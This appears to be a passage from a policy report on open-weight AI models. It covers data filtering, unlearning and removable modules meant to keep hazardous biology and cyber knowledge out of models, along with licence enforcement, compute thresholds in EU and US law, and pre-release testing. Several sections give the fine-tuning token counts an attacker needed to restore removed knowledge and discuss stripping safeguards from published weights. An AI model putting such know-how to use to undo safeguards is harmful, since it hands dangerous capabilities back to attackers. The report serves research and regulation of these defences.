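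Starting safeguards during pretraining seems to help. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to match a model trained on all the text at predicting such papers.

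| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, the attacker's job took about 20 times longer with suppression than with filtering alone, and suppression did little harm to general ability. But the attacker still needed only two million tokens, which is around 1.5 million words, or 0.01 per cent of the text on which the model was originally trained.

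Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens here, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 300 million. Much of the gap probably comes from the tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the next word of a medical article, a skill that may improve quickly as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed. A legal standard of, say, ten million tokens would therefore mean little unless it also specified the test.

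### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer could train two models, one filtered and one unfiltered, but that would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), most of them at the technology company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, propose a cheaper method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They train a single model whose sensitive knowledge is stored largely in parts that the developer can delete.

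One method attaches small extra modules to the layers of an ordinary network, called the core. Each sensitive subject has its own modules. The core learns from general web text. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology modules process the text together. The modules always learn from it, but the core does so only about half the time. Specialist knowledge therefore collects in the modules. The developer could delete them before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users.

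The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised private code. After the team removed a module, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as one trained on filtered data. A single training run therefore replaced five. Removing modules continued to match filtering as the researchers increased the size of the models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

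Modules clearly outperformed filtering when half of the training documents lacked subject labels, as many would in practice. Filtering let the unlabelled virology papers through, and the resulting model handled the subjects it was meant to lack as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. That may still seem high, but Roland and colleagues suspect that small models owe much of their skill on any subject to general language ability.

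Their attacker also had only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data, and they expect partial recovery with more. They don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot would blur the separation.

This design requires training from scratch, so it cannot be applied to existing models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory adapted the idea to finished models that use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They added new experts, steered hazardous text towards them and trained the original experts to work without the new ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of unlearning to what remained.

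On Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model with 35 billion parameters, this method cut the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score rose only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% under the best rival method. The method worked less well on another model in the study, whose score rebounded to 55%.

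The comparison doesn't show how well the model would resist a hostile user, because the researchers did that fine-tuning with the hazardous experts still attached. They did this so that those experts could absorb whatever the model relearned, and deleted them afterwards. Somebody who downloads the public version has no such experts. The result does show that a developer can finish training a model without bringing most of the hazardous knowledge back.

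### Biology and hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Work on dangerous pathogens fits the first description fairly well, so a developer can remove specialist virology from the training data and still have a model that writes letters and computer programs.

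Performance in neighbouring subjects does fall. In the biology experiments by Jin and colleagues, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the fall in the score. A medical school might reasonably object to this loss of performance.

Hacking is harder to separate out because attackers and defenders draw on the same knowledge, a problem Casper and colleagues list as unsolved. Much of the skill involved also isn't specific to security. Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it usually managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach. Missing facts were rarely the problem, since browsing the web turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses because they also make a model a poor programmer.

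By one measure, Jin and colleagues removed security knowledge from Qwen3.5. Its score on the cybersecurity version of the WMDP exam fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, and its general scores barely changed. But the exam is multiple-choice, and none of the general tests involved writing or repairing software. The results therefore don't show whether the altered model had become worse at attacking networks, or whether it could still help defend one. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that understood an intruder's commands, and one trained to know nothing about them might have been no more useful than the closed models that refused.

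### What a regulator could require today

The easiest requirement would be disclosure. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded families of open language models from 2025. Six mentioned filtering data for safety, five of them in a paragraph or less. None mentioned training models to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what a hostile user could do by altering the model. Some developers may have done more than they reported. Requiring them to state which subjects they filtered, how much data they removed and what difference it made would take little work and would help explain cases like gpt-oss.

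A regulator could also require developers to filter a narrow part of biology out of their training data. Filtering appears to take under 1% of the computing used for training, although somebody would have to define the forbidden material. The requirement would have to apply before training starts, because developers can't filter data after a model has been trained on it. It wouldn't affect models already released, so it would achieve most with models more capable than those people can already download.

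Worst-case fine-tuning tests are also feasible, whether or not the law makes release depend on the result. Tse and colleagues call them a necessary step before publishing weights. Z.ai co-wrote that framework, but its 2025 report on GLM-4.5 mentioned no such test. There is still no standard set of attacks, so a developer that attacks its own model half-heartedly will get a good score.

Enforcement would depend on inspecting the developer's records or testing the finished model. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a developer excluded certain data from training, but Casper and colleagues judge them far too slow for training runs with trillions of pieces of data.

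These methods could not satisfy a law that required published weights to be safe in themselves. The experiments on filtering, suppression and modules all used text, so they do not show whether the methods would work on the image generators used to make sexual deepfakes. For language models, no method is yet guaranteed to stop a determined team with good data from teaching a model what its developer left out, or to stop the model from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

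## Licence terms that forbid harmful uses

A developer that cannot make published weights safe can still release them with a licence, a document that sets out what people may do with them. Licences work for ordinary software because copyright law forbids anyone but the owner to copy or change a program. The owner lifts that ban on certain terms and can sue anyone who breaks them. It is doubtful whether this works for model weights.

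### Three kinds of licence

The MIT and Apache licences, written for ordinary software, do not forbid any particular use. Such licences are called permissive. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for example, allows anyone to "deal in the Software without restriction", provided they keep the copyright and permission notices in every copy.

A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) lists forbidden uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that builds such a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and up to 15 optional ones. People used it to write 308 licences in 14 months. The licence for Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Some clauses also forbid useful work. One version of the licence bans medical advice and the interpretation of medical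 results, so a clinic that used the model to help read blood tests would be in breach.

Large companies often write their own terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use and espionage. It also protects Meta's business by requiring services with more than 700 million users to get separate permission. Llama 2's terms barred people from using the model's outputs to improve rival language models, a restriction Meta dropped with Llama 3.1.

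| | MIT or Apache | RAIL | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | A list, such as harassment, deception and malware | A list, including warfare, espionage and incitement to violence |
| Commercial limits | None | Depends on the version; one allows research only | Separate permission above 700 million users |
| Duties when passing the model on | Include the licence text and notices | Include the original restrictions | Include the original terms; since Llama 3.1, start a modified model's name with "Llama" |

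Under a RAIL or Llama licence, anyone who fine-tunes the model and publishes the result must pass on the restrictions. It is less clear how far this duty extends. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that programmers largely agree on what it means to modify or merge code, whereas far more things might count as derived from a model. A fine-tuned copy probably counts. A new model trained on the old one's outputs is a harder case, especially if its maker found those outputs online and never agreed to any terms.

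### From breach to court

To enforce a ban on harmful use, the publisher has to learn of the breach, find out who is responsible, show that it has a legal right to enforce, and obtain a remedy.

Violations are already hard to detect. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Software can scan public code to identify which model a program uses, but it can't tell whether someone is using the program to harass an ex-partner. Someone who runs the model at home leaves no public code to scan and no account records that would identify them.

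The weakest point of these licences is the legal right they rely on. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. For a similar reason, the US Copyright Office has refused to register images made from a prompt alone. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

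The best counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a protected collection of its training data, because developers rarely own the data and copying whatever is available online involves little creative selection. Developers would also have reason to avoid this argument, because it would help the authors and artists suing them for copying their work.

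No court had settled the matter by August 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient*. European law may offer another route. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that the EU's database right, which protects investment rather than authorship, could arguably cover weights.

Even with a valid copyright, a developer might not be able to sue for infringement when someone breaks a ban on harmful uses. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and covenants, which are promises. Breaking a condition can infringe copyright, but breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court treated the terms of an open-source software licence as conditions. A ban on harassment has much less to do with copying, so a court could well treat it as a covenant.

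A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Somebody who gets the weights from a friend or an unofficial site may not have agreed to the licence. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid people to copy material that copyright law lets them copy.

Developers have done little to enforce their licences. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices against unofficial copies of Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, although many people had made sexual images with Stable Diffusion in breach of its licence. The weak legal position and the lack of a motive may both explain this. Only the model's publisher can enforce the licence, but the person in the image suffers the harm, so the publisher would gain little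 from a costly lawsuit.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In one well-known case, the users identified themselves. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. They built ChatBIT, a model intended for gathering intelligence and informing operational decisions, by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 military dialogue records. In another paper, two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

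Meta's terms forbid the Chinese military from using its models, and the company told Reuters that any such use was "unauthorized". But Pomfret and Pang note that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms once a model is public. A US court judgment would probably have had little effect on a Chinese army institute.

The breach may not have done much harm. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data behind most such models. Her point about scale is reasonable, though Meta had an interest in playing the matter down.

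### How often the terms survive

The largest study of licence compliance is *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for 9,112 of the more popular models. They found about 136,000 projects whose code loaded one of these models and didn't just mention it.

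Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% had conflicting licences. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a restrictive AI licence and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links that began with a restrictive AI licence kept it. The researchers call this loss of terms "license drift".

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which largely overlook terms specific to AI, the figure is 3.2%. The study also compared only stated licences and did not examine what people did with the programs. A program may carry a permissive licence for its own code and still comply if it includes the model's terms. A program that downloads the weights from Hugging Face each time it runs may not be redistributing the model. The researchers estimate that project owners could resolve 86% of the conflicts by choosing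 a different licence, which suggests that the owners were careless more than defiant.

Members of the same team later studied compliance with a much easier obligation, passing on the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Among applications built on models that did include the text and a copyright notice, fewer than 6% kept the notice.

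Hardly any of these developers include a text file, though doing so takes almost no effort. They might still comply with a ban on harassment, since most of them presumably have no wish to harass anyone. But restrictions can influence later users only if those users see them, and the 2025 study suggests that they seldom do.

### Why deepfake developers felt unable to control use

Some developers dislike what people do with their work and still reject restrictions. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source program for swapping faces in video. Its leaders publicly opposed non-consensual pornography but believed they could do little to prevent it.

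One reason was the program's licence, the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the software for any purpose and requires modified versions to carry the same licence. Supporters of free software call the right to run it for any purpose "Freedom 0". The leaders had chosen this licence themselves, but contributors now considered it irreversible. One said they would have to rewrite the whole program to change the licence.

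They were also sceptical of technical limits. Anyone could delete a filter from the code, and one leader feared users would move to a copy whose community had no ethical rules. Several people thought deepfakes would spread whatever they did, because rival programs already existed. Others compared the program to Photoshop and held the user solely responsible.

The wider open-source movement also objects to such terms on principle. Widder's Stack Overflow article *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) reports that the Free Software Foundation opposes even a ban on use in torture. The foundation considers such a ban unenforceable and adds that if every author imposed a different moral code, nobody could follow them all. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says, "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil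 people freedom, too."

The developers had more influence than they realised. They refused technical help to people making pornography and banned those who asked for it. One participant thought a filter would stop many users who only wanted the end result, though not skilled programmers. Outside pressure also had an effect. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader adopted a code of conduct to get the login page removed.

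The norms had limits. Another leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were making pornography with the program, but overlooked it because the reports helped improve the software. The interviews show how the developers reasoned, but do not measure how many abusive videos their rules prevented. Widder and colleagues chose the project for its unusual willingness to discuss ethics, so other communities may do less.

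### The case for licences

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for such terms, argued that licences would complement legislation and help to establish norms. There is some sign that these norms are forming. By 2025, the clauses in different developers' licences had become more alike, which McDuff and colleagues read as a growing consensus on what a model should not do.

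Licences may also restrain businesses. A bank or software company has lawyers who read the terms and customers who might object to a breach, so it may comply with a term even if no court has tested it. A model hub can cite a breach of the licence when it removes a modified model, without first winning a lawsuit. These effects are plausible, but the compliance studies did not measure them, and the people most likely to obey a licence rarely make abuse images.

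Restrictive licences also cover only a minority of models. McDuff and colleagues found that, of the almost 650,000 Hugging Face models with any licence, 12.1% had restrictive licences and 61.5% had open-source ones. Alibaba's Qwen models were among those without use restrictions. DeepSeek published its V3 model with restrictions and then released R1 under the MIT licence. Anyone worried about breaking a restrictive licence can easily choose a model without one. One way to test whether the terms matter would be to compare misuse before and after a developer drops them, as DeepSeek did.

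### If the state required the terms

California has tried a limited version of these licence terms. As passed in 2024, its AI Transparency Act requires companies to build hidden labels into the images and other media that their systems generate. A company that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the labelling working. If the company learns that the licensee has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

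A law like this removes much of the doubt over copyright, because the duty to stop comes from the statute. It could also bind people who never agreed to a contract, and let public officials sue when the publisher has no reason to. NTIA has described a stronger option, in which an agency would review and approve a model's licence before the developer could publish the weights.

Neither measure would make breaches easier to detect. Revoking a licence cuts off a customer who uses a company's servers, but a downloaded copy keeps working. The rule would also have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes under the MIT licence. Someone making child abuse images is already committing a serious crime, so breaking a licence would hardly matter to them.

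Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly than leave companies to write the rules. Private terms can also discourage legitimate research. While researchers were testing whether Midjourney's closed image generator reproduced copyrighted work, Midjourney threatened in its terms that if a user's infringement cost the company money, it would "collect that money" from the user. Midjourney removed the threat after researchers complained.

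Public authorities can already act against harmful uses without relying on a licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make non-consensual sexual images. The case relied on California's business law, so the city did not have to prove that anyone owned the weights.

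## Compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A law that places duties on developers before release needs a rule for which models it covers. The European Union and three American states use a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation that triggers the law. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

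One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips, whereas tests can reveal a model's dangers only once it exists. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities, hobbyists and most small companies. Training computation has been a fair guide to capability, too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in training computation brought roughly the same gain in capability.

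### Counting the operations

Developers often keep the total secret, but outsiders can estimate it if they know the model's size and how much text it was trained on:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter used, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

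Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, uses only some of its own.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token (N) | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated operations (6ND) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
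| Above the EU line of 10²⁵? | Yes, by a factor of 3.8 | No, about a third of it |
| Above the state line of 10²⁶? | No, 38% of it | No, about 3% of it |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters. Using that figure in the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁵, which wrongly places the model above the EU line. Both models were among the strongest open-weight models of their time, and neither comes near the American line. DeepSeek-V3 would have stayed just under it even with 30 times as much training text.

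The formula covers only pretraining. California's law also counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving feedback.

### What the EU asks of open models

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market has to write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but only if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users from this exemption, so the clause in Llama's licence about services with more than 700 million users disqualifies the model.

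A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise, and releasing it under an open licence does not exempt it. The developer has to notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this power with the fixed thresholds in American bills.

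Foreign developers have the same duties if they supply the European market. Those without a European office must normally appoint a representative there, but developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are also exempt from this requirement. A Chinese company that publishes a model of DeepSeek-V3's size under the MIT licence therefore has to provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

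The guidelines also cover people who modify a model. As a rule of thumb, a modifier takes on a developer's duties after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. By the same formula, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore biological knowledge to their filtered models, takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.002% of the original total. Almost nobody who strips a model's safeguards would come close to the limit.

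These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but withdrawing an open-weight model would end only the official downloads.

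### What the American states ask

None of the three state laws forbids publishing weights or requires official permission to do so, although some proposed federal bills would add approval powers. California's law, SB 53, is based on the idea that companies know more about the risks than officials do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims.

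Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the structure that the three laws share. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as "large" and must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

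| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the fullest duties | $500 million, for the fullest duties | $500 million, for the fullest duties |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
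| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Varies with severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audit requirement in July 2026 as the first of its kind in any state.

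SB 53 applies to open models because its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people copy or modify it, which covers publishing the weights. Its duty to secure weights against theft covers only unreleased weights. The law's definition of risk leaves out information that anybody could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is close to a test of marginal risk, but the comparison excludes existing AI models. A developer therefore could not defend a release, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss, by showing that another open model was already about as capable.

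An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. The final version applied this duty only to copies the developer controlled. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the state bills that followed.

SB 53 also applies to foreign publishers, because it defines a frontier developer by the computation used, not the company's location. A company as large as Alibaba would also pass the revenue test, but collecting a fine from a firm with no American assets would be difficult. In practice, the compute threshold excludes more models than geography does. It also excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes, because a person becomes a frontier developer only by using enough computation themselves to exceed the threshold.

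The state laws also cover only disasters, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They do not apply to sexual deepfakes or ordinary fraud, however large the model is. The European list of risks is wider and includes violations of people's rights, but the image generators behind most sexual deepfakes are far too small to reach the European compute threshold.

### When the same ability takes less computation

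In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

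The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. The models therefore fall below California's threshold even under its broad counting method. The word "most" allows for exceptions, however, and Vladimir Nesov, who tries to estimate the size of training runs from outside, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

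Ho and colleagues estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. They first compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama to see how much capability extra computation adds. They chose Llama because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation the same way. They then attributed any further improvement in leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year.

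If that rate held, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 used. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about 15 months of progress. But the estimate is very uncertain, since the three Llama generations contained only four models each and gave results ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. At the fiftyfold rate, progress would offset a tenfold cut in seven months.

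A fixed compute threshold works better for closed models than for the open models that later match them. Suppose a closed model is trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and an open developer matches it six months later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, the open developer needs only about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The state laws would then cover the closed model but not the equally capable open one, even though only the open model's weights can't be recalled.

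This calculation may overstate what small developers can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help mainly in large training runs. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. A team with a modest budget would then gain much less than the average rate implies.

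Distillation works in small developers' favour. A distilled model benefits from the computation spent on the model that taught it, but California's definition does not mention the teacher's training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the teacher's computation would have distorted it. A law could cover these models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. Applying that rule to a foreign developer would still require proof of where the developer's training data came from.

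### Computation after pretraining

Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between pretraining and ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149.

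The state laws count the computation used for reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is not a loophole by itself. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for pretraining, and a single total gives both the same weight. Kaplan's figures don't show how large the difference is, because they don't include how much computation each stage took.

None of these laws counts the computation used to run a finished model, although letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times can produce better answers. Generating a token takes about 2N operations. Having DeepSeek-V3 generate ten billion tokens to search for a flaw in a program would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.02% of its training computation. Users of a downloaded model can run it as much as they can afford to, and neither the publisher nor a regulator would know.

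### A first filter

Supporters of thresholds can accept most of this. In their view, the compute count only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests can then show whether a given model is dangerous. The count is easy to apply, and when it flags a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork. It can also be applied in advance, which matters most for open weights.

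The argument is weaker for models the filter misses, because nobody is required to test them. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, and it can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. California's law provides for regular recommendations on whether to update its definitions, but legislators would have to act on them.

Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that American lawmakers lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs and cover only developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes McCandlish as saying that the lower threshold might newly cover more of Anthropic's models than its rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

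McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the intrusion into Hugging Face outside regulation. This is hard to assess because, as he acknowledged, Anthropic does not know how much computation other developers use. The intrusion might not have counted as a critical incident anyway, since the state definitions mostly require actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property, and Hugging Face reported stolen credentials.

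David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to a bill that he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that a compute threshold of 10²⁵ "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Training costs are falling, so more companies will be able to afford a run of that size. Anthropic's published proposal would exempt start-ups until their revenue or research budget became very large. If the bill contains the same exemption, it answers much of his objection.

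Revenue, however, shows whether a company can afford to comply and is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. This is especially true for open models, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing from a very capable one. The research-spending test covers some of these developers, but it would still miss a small team that fine-tuned or distilled someone else's model.

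The number of users is another possible trigger. The EU Act lists it among the grounds for designating a model, and presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union have access. Users are harder to count for open models than for closed ones, whose providers can count accounts. An open model's publisher can count downloads from its own page, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Popularity is also a weak guide to catastrophic risk, because one capable user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

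Regulators care about capability, and Anthropic expects that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on it. A legislature could, for example, cover any model that completes a simulated network attack like the one AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3. It would then have to decide who would test thousands of small models, how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, and what to do when the test becomes too easy. A compute threshold could limit testing to a manageable number of models, but it would have to be low enough to include efficient ones.

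Even the simple count requires some trust in the developer. The leading companies normally keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates can be badly wrong. Nesov estimated that one generation of Claude Opus took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, then, after Anthropic's disclosure, reworked the estimate for a model pretrained with a quarter of that. For an open model, outsiders can read N from the published files, but they have to rely on the developer for D.

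### Have the laws changed what developers do?

Evidence is thin, partly because the laws are new. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the Commission had been able to impose fines for four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. No before-and-after measure of harm appears to exist.

CSIS observes that the state bills that became law largely match what the industry was already doing, while more demanding bills failed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, well before any of these laws required it, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A framework published under SB 53 is therefore poor evidence that the law changed anything, although the law makes it riskier for a company to stop publishing one. Anthropic's disclosure about training computation, probably the most useful evidence yet on where to set the threshold, was also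 voluntary.

European regulation has affected at least one open release. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, published in September 2024, withheld the rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation. However, the dispute was mainly about the use of personal data in training, and the AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply. The restriction was only a licence term, so the files would still have worked in the EU.

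A better test would be whether developers take precautions they did not take before. For example, Casper and colleagues found worst-case fine-tuning tests in only one of ten reports from 2025. Repeating that count for models released in 2027, above and below each threshold, would show whether the laws had made such tests more common.

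## Pre-release testing, government approval and staged release

A compute threshold can at most determine which models get tested. Open-weight models have to be tested before their weights are published. Some developers already run such tests voluntarily. Several bills in the US Congress would require outside evaluation, and one would require government approval before release.

### Testing what a model could become

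The tester first measures what the model can do in a dangerous subject with its trained refusals in place, as the developer intends to release it. If the model is closed, customers will get roughly this version, unless they jailbreak it. If the model is open, the tester then alters the weights as an attacker would and measures again. Fine-tuning is the usual method, but Tse and colleagues list others, including merging the model with another. The developer compares the highest score with a limit set in advance, then decides whether to publish the weights, delay their release, restrict them to certain users or keep them private.

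Testing a model only by prompting it shows the minimum that an attacker could get out of the weights. Tests that alter the model give a better estimate of the maximum, but they can't establish it because someone may find a better method after release.

Open weights therefore need a wider safety margin than a closed model does. One way to express it is as a sum:

score as released + gain from modification + allowance for later improvements < limit

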